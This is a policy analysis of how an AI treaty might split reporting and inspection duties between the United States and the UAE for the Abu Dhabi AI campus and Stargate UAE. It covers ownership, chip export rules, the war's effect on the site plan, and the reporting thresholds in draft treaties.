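# Who would declare the Abu Dhabi AI campus under an AI treaty? Dividing reporting and inspection duties between the United States and the UAE

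## What is being built in Abu Dhabi, and why would a treaty need it declared?

The UAE–US AI Campus is a complex of data centres under construction in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates, with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it, largely for American cloud companies to use. Under a treaty to limit or monitor AI development, states would have to tell one another how much computing they have and where it is, and then let inspectors check. The campus would be awkward for such a treaty to cover because the land, buildings and power supply are Emirati, while much of the computing is meant for American companies. Each government could plausibly say that the reporting is the other's job, or that it is its own.

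Engineers measure the size of a data centre by the electric power it can draw, because power limits how many chips it can run. A single large AI data centre draws more than 50 megawatts, according to the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank cited by the Colombian newspaper El Colombiano. At five gigawatts (5,000 megawatts), the campus would match several dozen of these, perhaps close to a hundred. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that at full capacity the campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

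### The campus and Stargate UAE

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of the campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's press release *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described the plan at that point as a single 10-square-mile site with a science park, powered by nuclear, solar and gas. It would be the largest AI campus outside the United States. G42 would build it, and several American companies would help operate it. The two governments reserved the computing for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the few companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, that run cloud computing on the largest scale. Part of the case for the location was that nearly half the world's people live within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, close enough for a data centre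 there to answer them without much delay.

The announcement came with a new framework between the two governments, the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. Under it, the UAE undertook to keep advanced chips from being diverted, and both sides promised to tighten "know-your-customer" checks on who is buying time on the computers. The partnership's working group first met in April 2026, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). Washington and Abu Dhabi therefore already have reason to know a good deal about who uses the campus. But these assurances are between two partners, and a treaty would have to satisfy governments outside the partnership, some of them hostile to one or both.

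Stargate UAE, one part of the campus, is a 1-gigawatt cluster, which is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one job. Khazna Data Centres, a G42 company, is developing it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, according to Kamel (2025), in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*. The cluster is named after Stargate, the venture through which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank are building AI infrastructure.

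Even informed people often confuse the 5-gigawatt campus with the 1-gigawatt cluster. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, uses "Stargate UAE" for the entire campus and reports the Emirati minister's figure of more than $30 billion for it. A Reuters story published in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), gives $30 billion as the cost of the cluster alone. The cost per gigawatt is therefore about $6 billion in the first account and $30 billion in the second. The reported area also varies. Ten square miles is 26 square kilometres, but Kamel and Cabral both give 19.2.

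Sources use "first phase" for three different capacities. The U.S. Department of Commerce used "Phase 1" for the whole 1-gigawatt cluster, while Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, used "first phase" for the cluster's opening 200 megawatts. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) cites unnamed officials who promise a first phase of 500 megawatts by the end of the year. That figure may be a mistake, since the 2026 article also places Trump's visit of May 2025 "earlier this year", and Mubadala, G42 and the UAE's ambassador in Washington have all spoken of 200 megawatts. The ambiguity does little harm in a newspaper, but in a formal report to other governments, "first phase operational" could mean 200, 500 or 1,000 megawatts.

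### Is any of it running?

Nobody has publicly confirmed that it is, as of mid-November 2026.

In December 2025 Al Mubarak told a conference that the first 200 megawatts would be ready "at some point in the third quarter of next year", meaning by the end of September 2026. By then more than 5,000 workers were on the site and had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete, Kamel reports. G42 had said two months earlier that the full gigawatt would take three years. Early in 2026 the contractor ALEC told the Dubai stock market that the building structures were up and that the mechanical, electrical and plumbing work, the stage at which power and cooling go in, was well under way, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*.

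On 9 May the ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, said that a first batch of advanced chips had reached the UAE and that the 200 megawatts would come online "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). The Gulf was at war by then, but an executive at a state AI company told El Colombiano that work "never stopped", and the newspaper describes the 200 megawatts as almost finished. People familiar with the matter said the same in a September report in a Saudi business daily, الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) (roughly, "Gulf data-centre projects press ahead despite the risks of war"), and added that the companies took steps to protect workers at the height of the fighting.

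Six days later, on 11 September, Reuters reported a looser target for the 200 megawatts, giving the due date as "this year" without mentioning the quarter. The third quarter ended without any known announcement. In early November Abu Dhabi signed agreements with OpenAI, and Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026) describes OpenAI's models already running on graphics chips "within UAE data centres". This does not confirm that the 200 megawatts are in use, because those could be older buildings. The UAE had data centres and a couple of thousand advanced chips before Stargate.

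The first 200 megawatts is probably late, though perhaps not by much. The project's backers publicized even the weight of its steelwork (one and a half Eiffel Towers), so they would normally have announced its opening. But the war has given the UAE a reason for silence that it did not have in 2025, so the site may have opened without an announcement.

### The war and the revised plan

The war began in February 2026. After American and Israeli airstrikes, Iran fired missiles and drones at the Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered by September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the supposed site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Until then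 the location had not been public. Two people familiar with the matter have since confirmed to Reuters that the site lies near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran has targeted it too.

In the May speech that Khaleej Times covered, Al Otaiba said that the UAE was reviewing its data centres and would "harden what needs hardening". In September, six people told Reuters that the Emirati authorities were quietly revising the plan. Four of them said that the 5 gigawatts would now probably be spread across a network of data centres around the country rather than built on a single campus. Officials were considering putting some of the buildings underground, and two of the sources spoke of placing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The UAE's mountains are in the north and north-east, in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah.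 Three sources said the redesign included missile and drone interceptors and jamming equipment, and one mentioned blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. The first phase, here meaning the 1-gigawatt Stargate cluster, would stay where it is, with some added protection against air attack.

All six sources, who included an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives, spoke anonymously. The agency could not establish how close the authorities are to a final plan, or how the changes would affect cost and timing. G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its details were "subject to continuous review". The two accounts can be reconciled, because the sources also expect the first phase to go ahead largely as designed, and a "continuous review" leaves room to move the rest.

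If the sources are right, about 4 of the 5 gigawatts currently have no fixed location, so any statement about "the campus" needs a date. Before September 2026 the word meant one very large site in Abu Dhabi, but it may come to mean one large site and an unknown number of others in several emirates. Under a treaty, a state could have covered a single campus with one report and one visit. For a scattered network, it would have to list the sites and could leave some out.

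### What a declaration is for

In arms control, a declaration is a formal report that a treaty requires a state to make about facilities, equipment or activities. Diplomats also use the word for statements that don't require anyone to report anything, and the UAE appears to have endorsed one of these in San Francisco on 15 November 2026. It did so alongside Australia, India, Israel, Japan, the United Kingdom and others, under Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. The signatories set out which technologies and infrastructure they regard as sensitive and agreed to safeguard them together. The National's account of the text mentions no duty to count computers or disclose their number.

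No treaty now in force is known to oblige governments to open their data centres to foreign inspectors. This claim rests on the absence of any report of such a treaty, but one would be hard to miss. Some draft agreements on AI would create this duty, but governments have adopted none of them.

An AI treaty would first have to define the unit that each declaration covers, which might be a building, a cluster or a whole site. Each government would then collect figures from the companies concerned and file a declaration stating where the unit is, who owns it, how much power it can draw, and how many chips it holds and of what type. An international inspectorate would compare the declaration with other evidence, such as satellite pictures of the cooling plant or export records for the chips. It would then send inspectors to the site, who might count a random sample of racks, read the power meters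 and ask about any discrepancies. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks civil nuclear material in broadly the same way, with states keeping the accounts and inspectors auditing them.

Such a system has to establish whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. An inspector can settle whether it is correct by visiting the site it names. Establishing that it is complete is much harder, because the inspector has no file showing where an undeclared site might be.

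Satellites may well be enough to find the first phase, because a gigawatt of computing needs power lines and cooling plant that are visible from space. The site is so large that Iran's armed forces were able to publish a map of it. But a picture of a roof gives only a rough idea of how many chips are under it, and doesn't show whose they are or what they are being used for. A declaration would state the number of chips and name a party responsible for explaining any discrepancy. Pictures will also help less if part of the capacity is built underground or inside a mountain.

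### Counted twice, or not at all

Dividing a site between two countries can make this declaration system fail even if nobody lies. Nobody appears to have published this argument about Abu Dhabi, but it follows from what a declaration is. The host state is the country where a facility is located, here the UAE. The operator's home state is the country of nationality of the company running the computers, which may be the United States, or the UAE if an Emirati company runs them.

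An AI treaty might require each party to declare the AI computing "under its jurisdiction". If Stargate UAE were finished at 1,000 megawatts, with American companies running all of it, and both governments read that phrase broadly, the UAE would declare 1,000 megawatts because the machines are on its soil, and the United States would declare the same 1,000 because its companies run them. The treaty's register would then show 2,000 megawatts. Inspecting the site would not reveal the error, because an inspector with either declaration would find exactly what it describes. Someone would have to compare the two declarations and recognize that they cover the same machines, which would not be obvious if one called the site "Stargate UAE" and the other "UAE–US AI Campus, Phase 1".

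Under a treaty that capped each country's computing, double counting would set the same machines against two countries' allowances. It could also help a government hide a new data center. The register would list a gigawatt that does not exist, and a government that secretly built a real one could claim that the world had known about it for years.

Both governments could read "jurisdiction" narrowly. The UAE could hold that jurisdiction follows the company and leave the United States to declare the cluster, while the United States could hold that its jurisdiction stops at its borders and leave the declaration to the UAE. The cluster would then be missing from the register, though neither government would have broken the treaty as it understands it. If inspectors may enter only declared sites, they would have no right to inspect the cluster.

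In practice, the campus would probably be divided less neatly. Say that American companies run 600 of the 1,000 megawatts, an Emirati company runs 250, and 150 stand empty between customers. If each government reports only what its own companies run, the register shows 850, and neither government is responsible for the empty 150, so someone could move in unnoticed. Double counting can also hide the gap. Suppose an American and an Emirati company jointly run a 150-megawatt hall within the American 600. If both governments list it, the total returns to 1,000 while the empty 150 are still missing. Checking the total against the electricity bill would not reveal this, so inspectors would have to check unit by unit.

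Omission is the worse of the two errors. Inspectors can remove duplicates by comparing files, as long as the files give locations precisely enough to match, but they have to find an undeclared site themselves. A state that wants more room under a cap, or wants to avoid scrutiny, also gains from reading its duty to declare narrowly. Spreading the capacity over several emirates would increase the risk, because one 150-megawatt site among many is much easier to overlook than a 5-gigawatt campus, particularly when each government assumes that the other has listed it.

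Matching files by location creates a problem because the UAE had kept the location private until Iran published it. Declarations under arms-control treaties normally go to the other parties, and Iran might be a party to an AI treaty with wide membership. Negotiators could restrict who sees the coordinates, for instance by giving them only to the inspectorate, but every other member would then have to trust the inspectorate's word. After March 2026, the UAE would have good reason to insist on such a restriction.

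## Who owns, runs and uses the capacity, and how firm is the split?

A megawatt of capacity can involve companies of several nationalities, although the examples of double counting treated each one as either American or Emirati. The landlord is the company that owns the building and its plant, the operator is the company that runs the computers, and a tenant is a customer whose work runs on them. The landlord and the operator may be different companies, and a third may own the chips. At the campus, the landlord is the easiest of these to identify. Nobody has disclosed who owns the chips, and four-fifths of the planned capacity has no known operator.

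The table gives the position in mid-November 2026. "Presumably" and "probably" mark inferences.

| Role | Stargate UAE (1 GW) | The other 4 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Undisclosed, presumably Emirati | Undisclosed, and the sites may change |
| Building | Khazna, a G42 company | Presumably Khazna or another G42 company |
| Cooling and power equipment on site | Presumably Khazna | Undisclosed |
| Electricity supply | Emirati state utilities | Presumably the same utilities |
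| Chips | Undisclosed; G42 probably imported the first ones | Undisclosed |
| Running the computers | OpenAI and Oracle, under the 2025 plan | No company known to have signed |
| Customers' work | OpenAI's customers, possibly including Abu Dhabi's government | Unknown |

### Stargate UAE, role by role

Khazna's parent, G42, is chaired and controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, according to Fortune (2024). A senior official of the host state therefore controls the campus's landlord. Mubadala, the American private-equity firm Silver Lake and Microsoft also hold stakes in G42, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026) (roughly, "G42 considers raising billions of dollars"). Microsoft has also discussed taking space on the campus.

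The electricity is Emirati too. Two state-backed companies, Taqa and Ewec, are building a 1-gigawatt gas-fired plant at Al Dhafra to supply data centres, Zanon reports. The UAE does not yet let companies sign their own contracts with power producers, so an American operator would depend on the Emirati utility even if it owned all the chips in its data hall.

The chips matter more, since a limit on computing would mostly be a limit on chips, but the public record offers only clues about who owns them. In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce cleared G42 to buy 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300-class chips. In January G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that the first deliveries would bring Stargate's opening 200 megawatts online. Both details come from *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026), an article on the technology news site TNW. They suggest that G42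 imported the first chips for a cluster that two American companies are supposed to run. G42 may have kept the chips and leased them out, or resold them.

The chips are also too few for the opening 200-megawatt stage. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis in an American law and policy journal, estimates that 35,000 of them are enough for a 100-megawatt data centre. The other half of the stage therefore needed a later approval or a different buyer.

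One possible buyer is MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company and a partner of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank in the cluster. In July 2026 the Commerce Department promised to look favourably on licences for exports of semiconductors and servers involving MGX. As an investment company, MGX would presumably own any servers it imported and have someone else run them. MGX's ownership is a guess based on one sentence in a regulation, and Oracle or OpenAI could just as well own the hardware.

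The customers will come from more than one country. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, the UAE's ambassador in Washington said the cluster was meant to provide AI "in the UAE, U.S. and around the world". *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) describes OpenAI's new agreements with the emirate's government, its sovereign investment institutions and energy companies. If Stargate handles that work, part of an "American" cluster will be working for the Emirati state. Lee adds that funds in the region are reportedly discussing a share in OpenAI's next financing round, worth $20 billion to $30 billion. Investment therefore flows in both directions, since Microsoft owns part of the Emirati landlord and Gulf investors may buy more of the American operator.

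### The other four gigawatts

In September 2025 G42 was negotiating with Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI over space on the campus, and none had signed. This account comes from one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the talks, quoted in Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). Talks with Google and Microsoft were the most advanced. A month later a G42 executive, Talal Al Kaissi, publicly confirmed the outline, telling a Dubai technology fair that G42 was in "deep discussions" with other American hyperscalers about the remaining four gigawatts, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI* (2025).

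No signed agreement has become public since. Zanon wrote in October 2026 that everything beyond the first phase "remains on paper". The war and the revised plan would give any of these companies reason to wait.

Semafor's source also said that G42 wanted to buy from chipmakers other than Nvidia, naming AMD, Qualcomm and Cerebras, in which G42 holds a stake. G42 would have had less need to buy chips if the hyperscalers were bringing all their own hardware, so it may have expected to own some of the machines and sell computing time, as a cloud company does, instead of renting out empty halls. G42 would then own chips, and perhaps operate them, rather than being only the landlord.

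### Do Emirati companies have a reserved share?

No published text is known to show that the two governments reserved one part of the campus for American companies and left the rest to Emirati ones, though people sometimes describe it that way. The U.S. Department of Commerce reserved the computing for hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, and did not mention any capacity left for others. It also did not explain who would approve the cloud providers or whether the providers had to be American.

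Emirati sources describe terms that leave more room for Emirati users. The state news agency said the campus would serve "US hyperscalers and large enterprises", in a report the embassy published as *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), but it is unclear whether "US" also applies to the enterprises. A person familiar with the UAE's plans told The National (2025) that "approved UAE entities will have access to the chips they need". Al Otaiba likewise wrote that "approved UAE organizations" would buy regulated American technology under security rules and regular audits. These statements most likely mean that an Emirati company can operate on the campus once the right officials have approved it. Core42, G42's cloud division, is the obvious candidate. Nobody has published a megawatt figure for either side.

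The 80 and 20 per cent figures in circulation can be traced to a report published two days before the unveiling. In *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*, Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025) described a deal, still under negotiation, that would have let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027. G42 would have received 20 per cent of the chips, and American companies building data centres in the country would have received the other 80 per cent. Reuters also had the figure of 500,000 a year from unnamed sources, as KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* shows.

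That division applied to chips entering the whole country, so G42 could have put its fifth in any of its buildings, and the American companies could have put theirs outside the campus. Chip counts also convert only roughly into megawatts. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, estimated that 5 gigawatts would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the campus's other power use. Just Security's figure for the newer chips works out at nearly 3 kilowatts each. Three yearly batches would have given G42 300,000 chips, drawing between 600 and 860 megawatts. Even if G42 had sent all of them to the campus, they would have used 12 to 17 per cent of its capacity.

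Hawkins and colleagues put G42's share at the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, an older Nvidia model. On the same assumption of three batches, each new chip would count as three to five H100s. A reader who missed the word "equivalent" could therefore overestimate the number of chips allocated to G42 by several times.

The confusion is worse because two different shares are both one-fifth. Stargate UAE is 1 gigawatt, one-fifth of the campus's power, and American companies are to run it. It is the only gigawatt with named operators. G42's proposed share was one-fifth of the chips. Someone who confuses the two shares could mistakenly conclude that Emirati companies will get 1 gigawatt.

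It is also unclear whether the 80/20 division survived the negotiations. By November 2025 Washington had approved 35,000 chips for G42, well short of the 100,000 a year the company had sought. The rule that replaced those case-by-case approvals in July 2026 sets no annual quota and does not reserve a 20% share.

### Who may receive the chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, published the rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, in the Federal Register on 14 July 2026, four days after it took effect. An exporter still needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE unless the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives them) and every end user are on a list of approved entities.

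The list includes Emirati government agencies, among them the armed forces, as well as G42, its subsidiary G42 Cloud, and Core42. The remaining entries are eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors, so an Emirati company cannot get chips this way merely because the state owns it.

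Khazna is not on the list. BIS extended the American companies' approval to their subsidiaries but did not do the same for G42, naming only G42 Cloud. Khazna would therefore probably need its own approval to receive advanced chips without a licence. It could apply, and the Secretary of Commerce would have 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. Khazna's omission needn't delay Stargate, because the chips can go to G42, OpenAI or Oracle inside a building that Khazna owns, but it makes Khazna less likely to own the chips.

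The approval for G42 and Core42 lasts only until 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. BIS wrote in the rule's explanatory preamble that the two would have to apply to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. Under the regulation itself, however, the approval expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and there is no provision about becoming American. BIS could therefore extend the approval even if G42 remained Emirati. On a strict reading, G42 would still need BIS to act before the deadline if it became American.

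### How much does Washington still see?

Just Security argues that the rule surrenders American oversight. It says G42 has "near-unfettered access" to the best American chips, without the security conditions that the Commerce Department had attached to earlier shipments. It also argues that Chinese customers could now use data centres in the UAE remotely, because the limits on such use were conditions of export licences that G42 no longer needs.

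Lawyers who advise exporters describe a smaller change. The rule "does not generally ease exports of advanced computing items to the UAE", according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), because every buyer outside the list still needs a licence. Covington (2026), another law firm, notes that older end-use restrictions still apply. Exporters may still need a licence if they know, or have reason to know, that the chips will be used to train models for companies headquartered in China and that the models are for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, are closer to Just Security. They call the rule a "meaningful liberalization", though for AI chips it helps only recipients on the list.

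These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they deal with different companies. The law firms were writing for exporters, who have to check each customer against the list, and very little has changed for an unlisted Emirati company that wants AI chips. Just Security was writing about G42, whose position has changed a great deal. Just Security has the stronger argument on Chinese use, because the surviving limit is much narrower than a licence condition. It depends on what the exporter knows and on a military or weapons purpose.

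Al Kaissi, who by then ran Core42, called some of the commentary on the rule "inaccurate", and the company said the change would improve security, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026). Core42 is one of the rule's main beneficiaries, so its assurance carries limited weight without details that outsiders can check.

Washington has ways to monitor G42 that don't depend on licences. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing that G42 had agreed to build what he called a common operating picture, a system American officials could use to confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in the UAE in breach of export rules. TNW describes the system as covering clusters that G42 owns, so it may not cover Stargate if Oracle or OpenAI owns the chips there. BIS also keeps an export control officer in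 the UAE. It is not publicly known whether G42's monitoring duties continue in full now that its purchases don't depend on licences.

BIS also still requires exporters to keep records for shipments under licences and licence exceptions, and to file electronically for goods shipped under one exception, Strategic Trade Authorization. But approved companies can receive AI chips with neither a licence nor an exception, so this part of the rule does not clearly cover those shipments. Egan and colleagues advise exporters to continue their record-keeping and end-use checks anyway. The records would show the American government what entered the UAE, but not necessarily which hall the chips ended up in or who was running them a year later. Foreign governments would have no right to see the records.

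### G42 may become an American company

The April deadline has pushed G42 to consider changing its ownership. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (roughly, "Wall Street Journal: G42 explores selling shares to American investors") relays a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that the company was considering selling some shares to American investors. Just Security cites reports that Emirati officials went further, promising that G42 would become a company "mostly owned by U.S. investors".

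Bloomberg reported on 4 September that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. TNW relayed the report without verifying it, and added that G42 had made no final decision and had declined to discuss confidential talks.

Nobody outside the two governments seems to know what would satisfy BIS. American export-control specialists told the business publication EnterpriseAM in November 2026 that they had never seen such a requirement. Registering G42 in an American state might be enough, or BIS might insist on a majority sale. A middle course would put the most sensitive parts of the company under American control, with a separate board. G42 told the publication that it already had "substantial ties to the United States" and would comply with all applicable requirements.

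The specialists also disagree about what Washington wants. BIS may have set the date to give itself a way out if chips or computing time reached China. It may want something to trade for Emirati investment in the United States, which the UAE has put at $1.4 trillion. Or the administration may want a stake, like the one it took in the chipmaker Intel.

A sale would cost G42 part of its business. The company sells "sovereign AI" to governments and important industries in the Middle East and Africa, promising that they can use its computers while keeping legal and political control of their work. But American law lets investigators with a warrant obtain data that American companies hold anywhere in the world. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" G42's pitch.

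An extension looks at least as likely as a sale. BIS can grant an extension by notice, and another temporary approval would preserve its leverage. A majority sale would require the Emirati leadership to give up control of a national champion. But this is a judgement about incentives, and the reported talks show that G42 is taking a sale seriously.

### How the label can change while the machines stay put

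Suppose that Core42 runs the 250 megawatts that the earlier example assigned to an Emirati company, in a hall that Khazna owns. American investors then buy 51 per cent of Core42's parent, G42, but the engineers, chips and customers stay the same. The 250 megawatts would immediately move from the Emirati column to the American one if nationality follows majority ownership, but would stay in the Emirati column if it follows the place of registration.

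Conversely, if G42's present shareholders moved Core42's business into a Delaware company and kept all the shares, the operator would be American by registration and Emirati by ownership. A test based on control might give yet another answer, because several American funds could together hold 51 per cent while Sheikh Tahnoon remained the largest single shareholder and chose the management.

Selling G42 to an American buyer would affect Khazna as well as Core42's halls. Unless the sellers excluded Khazna from the sale, Stargate UAE's landlord would have an American majority owner. The cluster could then have an American landlord and American operators on Emirati soil, with no change to the hardware. The choice of nationality test would decide which government counted the capacity, so the treaty's negotiators would have to agree on the test in advance.

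Leases can change the operator more quickly, and probably more quietly. Core42 might lease Microsoft 100 of its 250 megawatts, including the chips, for 18 months. Microsoft would run the chips until the lease ended, and Core42 would then take them back. An American company with spare capacity could also lease a hall to Core42. Under American export rules, such a lease could count as an in-country transfer, which normally requires a licence for these chips. Core42 and Microsoft would not need one because both are on the approved list, so BIS might not learn of the lease through licensing, and satellite pictures wouldn't reveal it.

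Hosting is harder to classify because two companies share the operator's job. Under a 2024 agreement, Microsoft managed a set of chips in the UAE, while G42 had permission to sell Microsoft's services on them. This account is third-hand, from a blog (Awesome Capital, 2025) that reposted a summary of a New York Times report, but the arrangement is a plausible and common way to sell cloud computing. An official who went by control of the machines would list Microsoft as the operator, while one who went by the name on customers' contracts might list G42. If the customer were the Emirati armed forces, a third official might list the capacity as the UAE's own military computing.

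G42 also hopes to bring in other governments. Semafor's source described a plan for "digital embassies", in which foreign states would keep their data in the UAE as insurance against natural disasters and cyber crime. A ministry from a third country could be the tenant in an Emirati building where an American company ran the computers. If G42 offered the ministry the legal control it promises its "sovereign AI" customers, the ministry might object to inspectors from the United States or the UAE.

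## What would have to be declared, and what counts as one site?

Before an AI treaty could divide reporting between the United States and the UAE, it would have to define what a state reports and how much of a place like the campus counts as one site. The definition of a site matters because a threshold would apply to each site separately. If four data halls count as four sites, each may fall below a threshold that the four together would far exceed.

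### What the drafts would have states report

The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work on AI far smarter than humans. It is written for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its reporting unit is the "covered chip cluster", meaning any set of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, with other chips converted into H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would have anything to report.

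Almost any AI data centre would pass that threshold. If one of Nvidia's GB300 chips counts as three H100s, the low end of the range implied by the chip deal reported in 2025, six GB300s would be enough. Nvidia sells them in racks of 72. Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts would hold about 100,000 GB300s at Heim's 2 kilowatts per chip, or about 70,000 on Just Security's estimate. At three H100s each, 100,000 GB300s would equal 300,000 H100s, nearly 19,000 times the threshold.

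Each party would have 120 days to give a central technical body a register of its clusters. The register would show where the chips are, their type and number, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The party would have to update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips, even within a country, would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until the body certified their destruction. The register would not have to include power. Scher and colleagues treat electricity consumption as one of several clues for finding hidden chips.

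The draft would also require parties to report training runs above 10²² operations before starting them, and it would ban new runs above 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the reporting threshold and two years to reach the ban. On the same assumptions, the chips in Abu Dhabi's opening stage, all working together, would reach the first in about half a minute and the second in just under an hour. The draft would bar the campus from training new frontier models, so its operators would mostly run existing ones.

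The draft is vaguer about who must report. "Each Party" must ensure that all clusters "within their jurisdiction" are in declared facilities, and must report training runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction", but the register covers "their" clusters. The definitions article does not define "jurisdiction" or specify whether "their" refers to location or ownership. A hall in Abu Dhabi full of Oracle's machines could therefore appear on the Emirati register, the American one, both or neither.

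*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies how to check rules on AI rather than which rules to adopt, and it considers much larger amounts of computing. It is concerned with "thousands" of high-end chips running for several months, and suggests that hundreds of thousands might be a more practical threshold. The paper treats chips as one cluster if a single entity controls them, even when they are spread over many locations, and uses "data centre" to mean the building, which may hold several clusters.

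Under the scheme, organisations that "own or use" computing on this scale would have to declare it. If G42 owned the first chips and Oracle ran them, both companies would file, and the same chips would appear twice by design. The register would need separate columns for owners and users to avoid double counting.

A declaration of use would also be far more intrusive. It would include training code, data and a model's weights. The weights are the numbers the model learns in training, and a rival could steal them. Baker and colleagues propose protecting this material with secure hardware on which inspectors could run agreed tests without copying it.

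Baker and colleagues worry less about declarations of ownership. They acknowledge that an enemy could use the list to choose targets, but point out that a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They published this in July 2025, eight months before Iran's attacks, and Emirati officials would probably find the comparison less comforting now. Scher and colleagues cite a related precedent, the START I treaty of 1991, under which the two powers exchanged coordinates and site diagrams in a classified agreement. Such a list would be much harder to keep secret among a hundred governments than between two.

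In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led group (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that developers will be able to train large models across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. They chose this deliberately pessimistic assumption so that their proposals would still work if it came true. In that case, rules would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. They leave negotiators to decide whether to include only the newest AI chips, older ones too, or even the graphics chips in home computers, of which there are a "staggering number".

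### The American proposal of 2024

The United States once came close to requiring regular reports of this kind from its own companies. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make companies report powerful AI models and the clusters that could train them. BIS proposed detailed rules in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. The rules relied on a statute for supplying the national defence, and BIS would have treated the reports as confidential.

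A company would have had to report a cluster if its theoretical top speed exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and its machines were "transitively connected" by data-centre networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. It would also have had to report a training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations, ten thousand times the reporting level in Scher and colleagues' draft. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted that Biden's order had set the networking threshold at 100 gigabits per second. By tripling it, BIS would have excluded more loosely connected machines.

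"Transitively" means that if fast cables run from hall A to hall B and from B to C, all three halls form one cluster, even without a cable between A and C. But the proposal did not explain whether to measure the speed of each cable or their combined speed. Ten 100-gigabit cables together carry 1,000 gigabits per second between two halls, although none exceeds the 300-gigabit limit on its own. Scher and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by adding up the links between machines. They set their limit at 25 gigabits per second because ordinary internet connections outside data centres are slower than that.

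BIS also did not specify the numerical precision. AI chips work roughly twice as fast when they use numbers half as long, so the same machines could be above or below the threshold depending on which precision their owner used. At 16-bit precision, reaching the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 100,000 H100s or 34,000 GB300s, a third of Abu Dhabi's opening stage. At 8-bit precision, half as many would be enough.

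The duty applied to "covered U.S. persons", which included American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and entities organised under American law, "including foreign branches". They would have had to report acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster, and the definition did not limit this to clusters in the United States. Oracle would therefore have had to report any large enough cluster it owned in Abu Dhabi through a branch. It is less clear whether the duty would have covered a cluster owned through a separate Emirati subsidiary. G42, as an Emirati company, would not have had to report.

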